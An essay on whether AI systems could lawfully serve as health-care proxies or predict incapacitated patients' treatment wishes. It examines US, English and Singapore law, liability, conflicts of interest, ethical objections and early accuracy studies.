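An AI legal proxy could make decisions without anyone's approval. If it refused the operation on Ruth's windpipe, her doctors would have to treat the refusal much as if it came from Ruth. Human agents can already have this power under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law that US states can adopt. Under the Act, an agent's decision takes effect without a judge's approval, and clinicians must follow it as if the patient had made it while she had capacity. There are a few exceptions, such as when the decision calls for care that goes against accepted medical standards.

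Some of the Singapore participants wanted an AI to have the legal authority to decide. Singapore law, the law in England and Wales, and the US model Act do not allow this, but the reasons for wanting it are serious.

### Patients with nobody, and patients with the wrong somebody

An AI legal proxy would most help unrepresented patients, who lack capacity and have neither a surrogate nor a usable directive. The six Singapore participants without a trusted proxy and the few referrals to England's advocacy service in its first year do not establish how common such patients are, but Sim and colleagues expect their number to grow as societies age.

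In England, doctors decide for these patients after hearing from an independent advocate. The US model Act provides more ways to find a surrogate. It ranks nine classes of people, from anyone the patient has chosen, even orally, down to any adult who has shown special care and concern and is familiar with the patient's values. A neighbour who visits every week might qualify. If nobody does, a court can appoint a guardian, who may never have met the patient. An AI that a patient had trained for ten years would have far more evidence of their wishes than a guardian who had just met them.

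The ranking can also result in a surrogate the patient would not have wanted. Adult children come before an unmarried partner who lives with the patient. A son who has not spoken to his mother for 20 years outranks the man she has lived with for 15, unless she has said otherwise or a doctor finds that the son is unwilling or unable to carry out a surrogate's duties.

Under the model Act, the doctor follows the majority when children disagree. Ruth has two children, so if they disagree, there is no majority. Her doctor would then have to seek the views of any other child or parent who could be reached. If the vote was still tied, the Act would leave the decision to the state's other laws, whereas an AI with legal authority would break the tie.

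Giving an AI the authority to decide might also spare relatives some guilt. Participant 1 in the Singapore study, one of the six without a trusted proxy, hoped for this on behalf of her young children. But the relief is likely to be partial. If Ruth's children could challenge the AI's decision in court, they would still have to decide whether to do so, and a daughter who let it stand might feel almost as responsible as if she had made it herself.

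The argument from choice applies even to people with loving families. Under the model Act, a patient must recognise the person she is appointing as her agent and understand the general nature of their relationship, but she doesn't have to show that this person would predict her wishes correctly. Ruth could appoint a careless nephew she had met twice. It seems odd to respect that choice but not let her appoint a program she had tested on 50 scenarios.

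Many people would welcome some role for a predictor. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people who imagined losing capacity in a car accident. Of these, 78.9% wanted a predictor included in the decision-making process and 15.2% did not. But including a predictor is a much smaller step than obeying it, so the survey doesn't show how many would appoint one as their proxy.

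### CareDecider and PrefList

*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes how such an appointment might work with an invented program called CareDecider. Patients would give CareDecider basic details about themselves and answer some questions like those on an advance directive. They would then print and sign a medical power of attorney naming CareDecider as their proxy, and give copies to their family and doctors. If a patient lost capacity, a doctor would log in with the patient's code and enter the prognosis and treatment options. CareDecider would estimate whether the patient would want aggressive treatment to keep them alive.

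In the paper's example, a middle-aged woman is in a coma after a car accident. She has almost no chance of cognitive recovery and would probably need artificial feeding for the rest of her life. Her profile describes her as strongly religious, and 97% of strongly religious users in the database want life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances. Using this and other factors, CareDecider reports with 94% confidence that she would want to be kept alive. (All these figures are fictional.)

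The woman in the example signed a form that made CareDecider her proxy, but nothing in the example suggests that she ever said she wanted artificial feeding in a permanent coma. The conclusion that she would want it comes largely from what other religious people said. CareDecider also produces an estimate rather than a decision. A doctor could easily act on 94%, but the paper does not specify what should happen at 55%. Somebody would have to set a threshold, and that person would be making part of the decision for every patient who used the program.

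The paper contrasts CareDecider with PrefList, which could use the same machine learning but only to choose questions. A 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission says his preferences would not change if he had a terminal illness and a year to live. PrefList then asks whether they would change if he had one month. His doctors later see his answers but no prediction. McElfresh and colleagues think this approach avoids some of the risk to patients' autonomy, "or perhaps conceals" it, since a program trained mostly on older white men might ask everyone else unhelpful questions.

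The paper leaves the question in its title open. It raises the questions of whether a computer should make health decisions for a person at all, and how to resolve a conflict between a directive written with a computer's help and a human agent. The 2023 model Act partly answers the second question by requiring an agent to follow the patient's directions. The man's answers to PrefList would therefore bind his agent. CareDecider's 94% would not bind an agent, because it is an inference about the woman and not a direction she gave.

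### Who may be a health-care agent

CareDecider's power of attorney would fail under the model Act, which defines an agent as "an individual appointed under a power of attorney for health care", and an individual as an adult or an emancipated minor. A model law has no force until a state adopts it. Delaware adopted the Act in September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware Senate Bill 309* (2024), and Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* also defines an agent as an individual. Nebraska's statute, in Counsel Stack's copy, imposes the same restriction by requiring "a natural person".

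In England and Wales, *Persons who lack capacity*, the first part of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, requires an attorney for health and welfare to be an individual aged 18 or over. If the power covers only property and money, the attorney can also be a trust corporation, an organisation authorised to manage other people's assets. In Singapore, the Office of the Public Guardian's *LPA Form 2* (2022), the official form for appointing a proxy, likewise allows a licensed trust company to act "for property and affairs only". Its guidance requires proxies to be at least 21.

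| | Health and personal welfare | Property and money |
|---|---|---|
| US model Act | An adult or emancipated minor | Outside the Act |
| England and Wales | An individual of 18 or over | The same, or a trust corporation |
| Singapore | An individual of 21 or over | The same, or a licensed trust company |

The right-hand column matters for AI because a trust company is already a legal person. It can sign contracts, and people can sue it, but it can't refuse a ventilator on a customer's behalf. Legal personhood would therefore not be enough to make an AI a health-care proxy. A legislature would also have to stop requiring the proxy to be a human being.

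A company can be given legal control of a person's house but not of her treatment, and the reasons for this are partly guesswork. One plausible reason is that a court can check a trustee's accounts years later but can't reverse a death. Another is that health decisions may depend on watching the patient. Under the model Act, a surrogate who does not know what the patient would want must give primary consideration to what she is communicating now, including without words. A relative at the bedside can notice that she flinches whenever a nurse clears her breathing tube, but an AI would need a camera or someone to report it.

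The distinction also gives supporters of AI proxies a possible way forward. Legislatures have already let organisations make some decisions for people without capacity, subject to licensing. They could also license a company to act as health-care agent and use an AI to reach its decisions. The company would hold the authority and be responsible for the results, and the AI would be its tool. That would be a large change, but it is easier to imagine than a statute that lets software hold a power of attorney in its own name.

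Courts have slightly more freedom than patients in whom they can appoint. The US model Act defines a guardian as a "person" appointed by a court, and its definition of a person includes companies and government agencies. Whether an agency can be a guardian depends on the state's other laws. In England and Wales, according to Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s19*, which gives the law as of 2009, a court-appointed deputy for health must again be an individual, though the court can appoint whoever holds a particular office. The deputy must also consent to the appointment, and it is hard to see what would count as consent from a program.

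Utah passed a law in 2024 denying AI legal personhood, and Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed the same. These measures don't change who can be a health-care proxy, because the role is already limited to an "individual", which an AI is not, whatever its other legal status. They would matter more if a state replaced "individual" with "person" in its health-care law. Companies could then become agents, but a ban on AI personhood would still prevent an AI from serving in its own name.

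### Naming a model in a directive

The nearest lawful substitute is a directive that asks a human to consult a particular AI. The model Act lets a health-care instruction cover "how a health-care decision will be made" and who should or should not be consulted. The instruction needs no witness and can be oral. A program is not a "person" under the Act's definition, but consulting one could be part of how the decision is made.

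The effect would depend on the wording. Ruth might have written one of these three instructions at 66:

1. "I have read the model's answers to these 30 questions, and I adopt them as my own."
2. "Whoever decides for me should run the model on my letters and give its estimate serious weight."
3. "Whoever decides for me must do whatever the model recommends."

The first is an ordinary directive, like any AI draft that Ruth had checked and signed. The second also looks safe, because it leaves a human in charge and treats the estimate as evidence of what Ruth would want. A surrogate under the model Act has to follow the patient's wishes as far as they are "known or reasonably ascertainable", and running a program that Ruth had chosen would be a reasonable way to try to ascertain them. Her daughter would also be fulfilling that duty if she read the estimate and rejected it because it overlooked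 the visit to the nursing home.

The third delegates the decision to the model instead of treating its output as evidence. Its defenders could point out that the Act defines an instruction broadly, as a direction that indicates the patient's goals, preferences or wishes, and includes conditional directions. "Operate if the model recommends it" has that form. Ruth also chose this way of deciding herself, which partly answers the objection, reported in Refolo and colleagues' review, that predictors may ignore how patients want others to reach a decision.

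But the instruction contains no view about the operation until the program runs. An instruction to "do whatever my neighbour Joan says" would give Joan the decision, and a court would probably ask whether Ruth had validly chosen Joan as her surrogate. A program could not be validly chosen, because a surrogate whom the patient chooses must be an individual. The Act does not address this case, and a court could decide either way. The better reading is probably that the third instruction is not binding but is still evidence that Ruth trusted the model. Otherwise, anyone could avoid the rule about who may be an agent by calling the appointment an instruction.

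English law supports the same conclusion more clearly. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an attorney, like a doctor, must act in the patient's best interests, and meets this duty if she reasonably believes that her decision serves those interests. An attorney who followed a model's recommendation without forming her own belief would not meet that test. She could rely on the model's estimate as one of her reasons, provided she had considered whether it was right. Singapore's official form likewise states that proxies must act in the person's best interests.

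Such a directive could go wrong if the company had withdrawn the model by the time Ruth was 74, or had changed it so much that her tests at 66 meant little. She could reduce the second risk by saving the model's answers to a few test questions when she signed, so that her family could check whether a later version still gave them. She should also say what happens if the model is unavailable. If she used the model Act's optional form to appoint an agent, she should look at the box that gives the agent permission to be flexible. Unless she marks it, her agent must follow her instructions even if the agent thinks something else would be better for her.

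Ruth could also have solved much of her children's problem without AI by appointing one of them. People with no suitable relative have fewer options, but Singapore lets them appoint a paid professional who is not related to them by blood or marriage, according to the legal guide *Mental Incapacity in Singapore*. A professional instructed to consult a model trained on the client's own answers might give the six Singapore participants much of what a legal AI proxy would, without any legislature having to redefine an agent. However, the professional would charge a fee and might barely know the client.

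### Who answers for a wrong decision

Human proxies have little legal liability for their mistakes, though critics of AI proxies often assume otherwise. Under the model Act, an agent has a fiduciary duty to be careful and loyal and to put the patient's wishes and interests ahead of their own. But the Act also protects agents and other surrogates from civil and criminal liability for decisions they make in a good-faith effort to meet their duties. According to the commentary, the decision itself "need not be reasonable". If Ruth's son sincerely misread his mother and chose two years of treatment that she would have hated, he would not be liable.

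The main advantage of human proxies is that people can question them, judge their motives and sometimes replace them. An AI can give reasons on request, but "good faith" refers to a state of mind, and courts have no settled way to look for one in a program. They would have to test the good faith of the company behind the AI instead.

Following an AI proxy would be riskier for the doctor than following a daughter. The Act protects a clinician who complies in good faith with a decision by another "person" whom she reasonably believes has authority, and its definition of a person does not include software. A doctor might instead rely on the separate protection for complying with a directive she reasonably believes is valid. That would be easier if Ruth had only asked for the model's estimate to carry weight. Until a statute explicitly covered AI proxies, a cautious hospital lawyer would probably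 tell doctors to make the decision themselves.

Ruth's family might instead seek damages from the developer. The model Act allows a patient or her estate to claim at least $50,000 (each state can change the figure) from a clinician or institution that intentionally breaches its duties, such as by ignoring a valid instruction. A program's wrong prediction is not an intentional breach, and its developer is neither a clinician nor a hospital. The Act leaves other claims open, including negligence. But to win damages for a bad prediction, the family would need to prove what Ruth would have chosen, which nobody could establish when she was ill.

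Some mistakes are much easier to prove. The AI might have used another patient's file, missed a statement Ruth recorded last year, or been a version she never approved. A workable liability rule could make the company responsible for errors like these without requiring a court to decide what Ruth wanted. The rule would require a complete record of what the AI used. Families would still have no remedy when the AI used the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, just as they have none when a well-meaning relative does the same.

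### Challenging or dismissing an AI

Under the model Act, a patient with capacity can revoke an agent's appointment by any act that clearly shows she intends to. The rules for revoking are stricter once a clinician has properly found that she lacks the capacity to do so. But even a patient without capacity can disqualify a relative or friend who became her surrogate by default, by clearly communicating, in words or otherwise, that she does not want that person to decide.

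An AI proxy would need similar rules, but they would be harder to apply. Suppose a man with dementia pushes away the tablet his AI proxy speaks through. He may be rejecting the proxy or just tired of the tablet. If his proxy were his brother and he turned away from him, people who knew them both could usually tell what he meant. A cautious rule would suspend the AI's authority whenever the patient appeared to object and give the decision to a human until somebody had worked out why.

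Some events should automatically suspend an AI proxy's authority. If a patient has appointed her husband as agent, the model Act cancels the appointment when either of them files for divorce, unless her directive says otherwise, because the relationship she relied on has changed. Selling the company that runs an AI proxy, or making a major update to the AI, could change the patient's relationship with the proxy just as much. A patient who still had capacity could then confirm the appointment. If she had lost capacity, the law would have to either require the old version to be kept running or end the appointment.

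The model Act also allows surrogates and health-care professionals to go to court. That would let both of Ruth's children contest an AI's decision. Unrepresented patients, who have the strongest claim to an AI proxy, have no children to do this, and the people most likely to notice a mistake would be the doctors and the hospital. A law allowing AI proxies could assign each of these patients a human advocate with the right to go to court, though that would bring back some of the staffing problem the AI was meant to solve.

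### When the owner gains from the answer

The model Act bars the owners, operators, employees and contractors of a nursing home from acting as agent for a resident who lacks capacity, unless they are related to the resident. Its commentary explains that residents become highly dependent on the home and its staff, so the agent needs to be independent of the home. That reasoning also applies to an AI that a nursing home owns or rents, but the rule would not cover such an AI because it disqualifies only individuals.

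The Act's bar does not extend to hospital staff, but other rules may be wider. *How to Be a Health Care Agent*, a guide from the New York cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering, tells patients that their agent cannot be a member of their care team. A hospital that supplied the proxy for its own patients would have a role in both offering treatment and deciding whether to accept it. The commentary to the model Act describes surrogates as a check on health-care professionals, and gives this as one reason doctors can't pick whichever relative they prefer. A hospital that could pick and adjust the proxy software would have more influence than a doctor who could choose among relatives.

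Financial interests could bias an AI proxy's decisions for or against treatment. An insurer saves money when a patient refuses expensive treatment, while a company that charges a monthly fee until the customer dies earns more if she accepts treatment that prolongs her life. Refolo and colleagues list among the arguments for predictors that they could help avoid unnecessary treatment and reduce costs. They also report that some experienced surrogates feared predictors would become a way to limit expensive care.

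An AI proxy could be biased without making any obviously bad decisions. Suppose it serves 1,000 patients and estimates the chance that each would refuse treatment, and the estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If it refuses treatment only when the estimate is above 80%, it refuses for 200 patients. If its owner lowers the threshold to 70%, it refuses for another 100. Each of those 100 families would see a decision supported by an estimate of at least 70%, which looks reasonable, and could not tell from their own case that the owner had lowered the threshold. Only someone with access to the settings and all 1,000 decisions could find out.

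A sensible rule would therefore ban any organisation that pays for a patient's care, or profits from it, from owning or configuring that patient's AI proxy. It would also require an outside auditor to check the threshold and any change to it. Monthly fees would need a separate rule, perhaps replacing them with a single payment in advance, so that the company earned the same whether the patient accepted or refused the ventilator.

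## The case against letting AI speak for patients

Some critics object to AI even when it has no legal power. They think a program should not tell Ruth's family what she would have wanted, even if her children make the decision and the program is right.

Starke and Jox (2024) present the purest form of this view in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*. They doubt that language models are reliable enough for the job, but they argue that even a perfect predictor would not fully respect a patient's autonomy, because respect also depends on how a decision is reached and what kind of agent reaches it. A coin toss could give Ruth's family the right answer, but nobody would think the coin had respected her. If Starke and Jox are right, no accuracy study can settle the matter in favour of predictors.

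Most of the dispute is about predictors rather than other kinds of AI, and much of it is in short commentaries. Refolo and colleagues found 16 articles on the subject, half of them commentaries, and counted more arguments against predictors than for them. That count is weak evidence about who is right, because journals often invite people to criticise a new proposal. In 2026, Earp and colleagues tried to answer every published critique of their P4 that they knew of, including 15 responses in one journal.

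### Evidence about people like her

The oldest objection targets population-based predictors, which infer a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares them with a legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car, and one company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city. A civil claim normally has to be only more likely than not, yet most American courts would not hold the company liable on the 99% figure alone. Even 99.9% would not be enough, because the courts want some evidence about the particular bus that hit her.

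In Sharadin's medical version, you sign a directive refusing extensive palliative care and later lose capacity. The hospital gives you the care anyway, because 99.94% of people with your demographic characteristics want it. (Nobody proposes using predictors this way.) People sometimes misjudge their own preferences, so the hospital may have made you more likely to get what you want. You still seem to have a complaint. One explanation is that the hospital treated your preferences as if your demographic group determined them, and ignored your ability to form and revise them for reasons.

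In 2024, Earp and colleagues cited Sharadin among the critics who hold this view, but he suspects that the problem is an illusion. Suppose a dinner guest brings wine because his host listens to public radio and he has read that such listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. The host may bristle at this explanation, because it sounds as if he thinks the radio chose her drinks. He can clear up the misunderstanding by saying that he only wanted to bring something she would like. Sharadin concludes only that if the bus case troubles someone, predictors should trouble them too.

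Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler have since defended predictors against several objections of this kind, and Mainz (2022) finds their defence convincing in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*. Their main point is that a predictor treats a fact about the patient as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for her to want it. Being born in the Midwest might help predict that someone would refuse aggressive treatment, though nobody refuses it for that reason. They also point out that a court starts by presuming that the defendant is not liable. When neither treatment is medically better and nobody knows what the patient wanted, there is no such presumption to overturn.

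This reply succeeds for a patient who left no other evidence. It doesn't explain why overriding the directive was wrong, but the reason probably has little to do with statistics. If the hospital had ignored your directive because your sister had an excellent record of guessing your wishes, you would have the same complaint, that you gave an instruction and the hospital disobeyed it.

The philosopher Stephen John raises a stricter objection. As Earp and colleagues described it in 2024, a strong form of his view allows a decision for a patient to rest only on reasons, values and evidence that she considered herself, or would have. That rules out too much. A husband who can tell from his wife's silence that she dislikes a plan does not disrespect her by using that evidence, even though she would never count her silence as a reason.

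Mainz raises a different problem: some people care how others work out their wishes. A woman might object to any method that reduces her to her age and insurance status, or that draws on her social media posts. He considers this a reason not to use a predictor, though not necessarily a decisive one. Earp and colleagues answer that people could decline in advance, but this only helps people who were asked. Ruth was not, so her children would have to guess whether she would mind the use of a predictor. They could not use the P4 to find out without doing what she might have objected to.

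### Two programs with the same answer

Suppose that Ruth would have refused the operation on her windpipe, which in real life nobody could know. One program has only her age and sex. It reports that 90% of women of 74 would refuse in these circumstances, and so predicts that she would. A second program has a letter in which she explained that she could accept a wheelchair but not a life without conversation. It also predicts that she would refuse. (The letter and all the figures here are invented.)

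The first program would have given the same answer whatever Ruth thought. Imagine 100 women like her, of whom 90 would refuse the operation and ten would accept it. The first program predicts refusal every time, so it is right about the 90 and wrong about the other ten. Say the second program, working from each woman's reasons, is right about 81 of the 90 and nine of the ten. Both programs are right about 90 of the 100 women, but the first is always wrong about a woman with the unusual wish, while the second has a 90% chance of being right about her. This gives the complaint about being treated as a statistic a definite meaning that doesn't depend on any theory of autonomy.

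Reasons are also useful when the facts change. If a doctor later says that Ruth has a good chance of speaking again, her family can see from her letter that this matters a great deal. They couldn't learn that from the 90% figure unless the survey asked about it. Her son can also dispute the letter, perhaps because she wrote it in the month after his father died.

Another weakness of the first program is that somebody chose age and sex as its inputs. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, points out that developers must decide which facts to include and how much weight to give each, and that several answers may be reasonable. One reasonable model might predict that Ruth would refuse and another that she would accept. Including her own reasons narrows the developers' choices, but someone still has to decide how much one letter should count.

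The second program can't supply a decision by Ruth. A letter about what she dreads does not authorise her doctors to act, which is why Funer and Hempeler rank a patient's choice above a forecast of it. But Ruth's daughter would also lack a decision by Ruth if she relied on the letter.

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024), a survey of German doctors, explains why the gap troubles some people more than others. If autonomy means making one's own decisions (sovereignty), neither a predictor nor a human surrogate can preserve it for an unconscious patient. If it means that decisions fit the patient's preferences (authenticity), an accurate predictor can help. The objection to the second program therefore works only as an objection to substituted judgment in general.

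Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, accepts that delivering the right treatment is not the same as respecting autonomy. He would instead justify predictors by their ability to honour a patient's unique identity or lighten the burden on surrogates. That seems a more honest justification because it is a more modest claim. It also favours the second program, because age and sex capture little of Ruth's identity.

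All of this assumes that the second program uses the letter. If that program is a fine-tuned P4, Ruth's family could not check whether it does, as Marchegiani argues.

### Whether a program can respect anyone

Starke and Jox hold that autonomy belongs to persons, who have consciousness, subjectivity and free will. They argue that only another autonomous agent can fully respect it, in a relationship where one person recognises the other. On this view, a program is not such an agent, so it can't give Ruth the respect she is owed, however good its answer.

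This objection has some merit. An apology written and sent by software may contain the right words, but the person who receives it can reasonably feel that nobody has apologised. Similarly, if Ruth could learn afterwards that a program had decided her treatment while her children waited in the corridor, she might feel abandoned even if she agreed with the decision.

Starke and Jox connect recognition with responsibility. When software helps with a diagnosis, doctors can usually find out later whether it was right. Nobody can check an end-of-life decision in this way, so whoever makes it has to live with not knowing, which a program cannot do. Starke and Jox worry that surrogates, doctors and even patients will hand over the decision in order to escape this burden.

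Earp and colleagues (2026) don't directly answer the recognition argument, but their description of the P4 suggests an answer. They see it as a narrow tool for providing information, and want hospital policies that keep relatives and clinicians responsible for the decision. Such a tool doesn't have to respect the patient, just as an X-ray machine doesn't have to recognise the patient as a person when the doctor who reads the image can. Ruth's daughter respects her mother by trying hard to find out what her mother wanted, and consulting a predictor could be part of that effort.

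That answer works as long as a person really decides, but Starke and Jox expect that surrogates will be neither able nor allowed to overrule a predictor that has proved more accurate than them. Their case against predictors therefore depends on a forecast about human behaviour as well as the claim about recognition. The evidence on human sign-off bears on whether people can resist a prediction.

The argument is much stronger against an AI with the authority to decide, though still not conclusive. If Ruth had studied such a system and appointed it, doctors who followed its decision would be recognising her, because they would be honouring her choice. This defence does not apply to an AI proxy assigned to a patient who never chose one. But that patient's alternative may be a court-appointed guardian who has never met her, and it is hard to say how much recognition she would get from a guardian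 like that.

### Parrots and reasons

Starke and Jox, whose commentary calls language models "parrots" in its title, argue that these models process text by probability without grasping its meaning. This leads them to two practical worries. One, which Marchegiani shares, is that a fine-tuned model might express the general public's view in the patient's own style. The other is that rewording a question can sometimes reverse a model's answer. A human surrogate whose decision about a ventilator changed with the doctor's phrasing would soon lose the role.

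The evidence they cite dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be more consistent. Earp and colleagues treat both worries as technical, because developers can adjust how strongly a model reflects the patient's own data and test different wordings before anyone relies on the answers. Starke and Jox also wanted someone to attempt a proof of principle, and have since helped to build a prototype predictor. Earp and colleagues call this ironic, but testing whether a predictor works is consistent with doubting that it would be enough.

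The deeper claim is that respecting Ruth means understanding and applying her personal reasoning, which people learn from sharing a life with her. Earp and colleagues reply that predictors probably lack conscious understanding but don't need it. It helps a family to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if they never learn why. Their 2024 paper similarly compares predictors to a surrogate who remembers what the patient said she wanted but not her reasons. Nobody would throw out that surrogate's report, and many patients can't explain their preferences anyway.

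The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the forgetful surrogate is passing on something the patient said about the treatment in question. A P4 is for cases where nobody has such a statement and someone must apply an old remark to a new situation. After visiting a nursing home, Ruth said that she would rather be dead. Whether that counts against the operation depends on what upset her there, which could have been the smell, the residents' dependence on staff, or a friend who no longer knew her.

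Earp and colleagues also make a concession that is in tension with their reply. When another critic, Schwan, asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values, they chose her values. They don't think doctors should withhold intravenous drugs just because a terror of needles would have made a patient refuse them. This is sensible, but a program that predicts only that she would refuse can't distinguish a phobia from a conviction. To predict the choice that fits her values, a P4 must represent her reasons at least well enough to tell the two apart. It might do this without consciousness, so the concession doesn't prove Starke and Jox entirely right.

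Relatives could do some of the sorting. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that explains its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father had been after a stroke. His family could then judge how much the email shows. People would supply the understanding, as the critics want, but someone would first have to check that the email exists.

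Rzepiński and colleagues, also among the critics answered in 2026, clearly demand too much of predictors. They want certainty that a decision matches the patient's preferences, and say that statistical inference can never provide it. No relative can provide it either, and doctors make most decisions without it.

### What relatives are for

Much of the case for predictors assumes that a surrogate's job is to guess correctly what the patient would choose. Some critics argue instead that a surrogate has to judge what to do within a relationship with the patient, and that a prediction may replace that judgment.

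Ruth's doctors put her chance of going home with help at about one in five, but that chance depends partly on who would help. If her son offered to move in, the odds would improve, and Ruth might have a stronger reason to accept the operation. If her daughter knew she could not cope with years of caring for her mother, she would have to say so. No analysis of Ruth's letters could predict what her children are willing to promise her, and they may not know until they have talked to each other.

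The critics describe several ways a prediction could interfere with that conversation. Rahimzadeh fears that relatives who disagree with it will face a heavier burden of proof. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues think a direct, numerical answer will be psychologically hard to resist. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko warn that doctors who rely on a P4 and leave out the people close to the patient will become more paternalistic.

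Earp and colleagues reply that families could choose not to use the P4, unless the patient was known to want it. They add that relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors. A conflicting prediction might help a relative notice that grief or money was influencing her. It could also support an adult child who has always deferred to a domineering parent and now has to decide for him.

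The last suggestion is a good one, but the first two replies are weaker. Ruth's children have equal standing, so if her son wants to run the program and her daughter doesn't, one of them will not get the choice. Once he knows the answer, she can hardly ignore it. Arguing with a P4 also differs from arguing with a doctor, who doesn't usually claim to know the patient better than her daughter does. The answer from a P4 trained on Ruth's letters seems to come from Ruth herself, and to reject it the daughter would have to insist that the program was wrong about her own mother. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts could add to relatives' stress and want tests to find out whether they do.

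A more radical position holds that families have a claim to decide regardless of what the patient wanted. Neither predictions of the patient's wishes nor substituted judgment would then matter much. As Earp and colleagues noted in 2024, citing Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, adopting this position would overturn current practice in many jurisdictions.

### Private messages and public faces

A P4 needs data about the patient, and the most revealing data are often things she never meant her family or doctors to see. Berger, another critic, asks who should have access to her texts and emails, and whether the wish to serve her justifies such an intrusive search. Mertes adds that patients may speak less freely to their doctors if someone is recording the conversation to train a model.

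Earp and colleagues rely on permission from the patient or a surrogate, with explicit consent for any recording. They suggest that developers could otherwise use only public material. They also point out that a hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so no personal data go to an outside company.

Running the model locally protects Ruth's privacy from a technology company, but she may be far more worried about her son. If the program's explanation included that she would refuse the operation because she dreaded living with him, it would reveal her secret even if no data left the building. Permission from a surrogate is a poor safeguard because the surrogate may be the person Ruth was hiding things from. The friends who wrote to her have not agreed to anything. The privacy reply therefore succeeds for patients who gave informed permission but largely fails for the rest.

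Using only public material avoids some of this, but it means learning from how people present themselves in public. Rahimzadeh observes that many people post only the version of their lives they want others to see. Gligorov and Randall add that fear of judgment shapes what people say in public about their preferences. Earp and colleagues respond by citing research on Facebook users, which found that those who felt able to express their "true self" online posted more often and more personally. They raise the possibility that software could therefore identify users whose posts are sincere, but the inference is weak because someone performing for an audience might also post often and emotionally.

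They reply more convincingly that ordinary planning has the same weakness. People discussing their care may play up religion or family loyalty and keep quiet about wanting freedom. Ruth signed her form with her son in the room, but a nurse who suspected that she was saying what he wanted to hear could have sent him out and asked her again. A ten-year-old online post allows no such follow-up. The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer answers that patients gave for this purpose over what they left online, and Earp and colleagues already allow for both sources.

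### Which roles the arguments exclude

Even if every objection succeeded, they would not all exclude the same things.

| Objection | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of evidence | Predictions from age, sex and similar facts, and decisions based on them | Predictions from the patient's own reasons |
| Recognition | An AI that decides, above all for a patient who never chose it | Prediction, if people can in practice reject it |
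| Lack of understanding | Predictions, decisions and arguments that apply old remarks to new situations | Repeating what the patient recorded |
| Relationship | Deciding without the family, or predicting against its wishes | A prediction the family asked for |
| Privacy | Any role that uses private data without permission | Any role based on answers the patient chose to give |

If Ruth agreed to a static advocate, which only repeats what she recorded, none of the five objections rules it out. The objections are stronger against an active advocate, because it makes inferences about cases she never discussed.

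Only the recognition argument could exclude AI from every role, including helping people plan. Starke and Jox recommend human advance care planning because, in their view, it achieves full respect for autonomy through meetings between people. But if a chatbot asks Ruth about her fears at 66, she can make her own choices, and working through her wishes with it exercises her autonomy much as using a book or a form would. She can also talk to her doctor afterwards. Gutiérrez-Lafrentz and colleagues call planning conversations irreplaceably human but still think a P4 should encourage planning, so even they do not want to exclude AI altogether.

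Critics who would do without predictors need another plan for patients who left no guidance. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, suggests giving people very strong incentives to write advance directives, and thinks these would be easy to introduce. Such incentives would probably lead many more people to sign directives. But a person who signs mainly for the reward may give the questions little thought, and her doctors would still have to treat the form as her considered choice. Starke and Jox say there is ample proof that comprehensive planning works, but other researchers dispute this. Neither incentives nor planning can help a patient who is already unconscious.

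## How accurately AI predicts what patients want

A predictor could help patients who left no guidance, but only if its predictions are accurate. In tests of several programs, the main scores ranged from about 70% to 80%. All the tests used hypothetical choices, and some used simulated patients. The original P4 design would learn from letters and emails, but none of the tested programs did.

### Predicting who wants resuscitation

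Starke and Jox, two of the critics of predictors, later helped to build one. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Starke and colleagues present it as the first proof of concept for a predictor trained by machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether each person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped.

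The researchers trained one model on demographic facts alone, another on the kind of data a hospital would probably hold, and a third, personalised model on richer information about what mattered to the person. According to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency doctor, this richer information included how much people minded being a burden or dying alone, how often they prayed and how lonely they were.

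The researchers used fivefold cross-validation to test the models on participants whose data had not been used to train them. They divided the participants into five groups, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been the test group. Average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. All three models beat the participants' own partners. Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), from the institute where Starke works, notes that this was the result "in this test setup".

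The partners' score needs a similar qualification. On Code & Cure, the presenters put it at around 58%, from about 800 participants with partners, and mentioned that a fair number of partners answered "I don't know", though they gave these figures loosely in conversation. If the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, it lowered the partners' score. Suppose 464 of 800 partners (58%) were right and 100 said they didn't know. Of the 700 who said yes or no, 66% would have been right. A program that always gives an answer doesn't lose marks this way, though a doctor would rather hear that a partner doesn't know than be given a guess.

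Predicting that everyone wanted resuscitation may have been more accurate than the partners' predictions. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 65.2% of older Swiss adults in the same survey programme wanted it. The two studies may not have used the same people, but if the share was similar, a rule that always predicted "yes" would have scored about 65%. The best model would then have been right about 54 more people in every 1,000, closing about 16% of the gap between the rule and a perfect score. The demographic model might also have done worse than the rule, since Code & Cure reports only that it scored above 60%.

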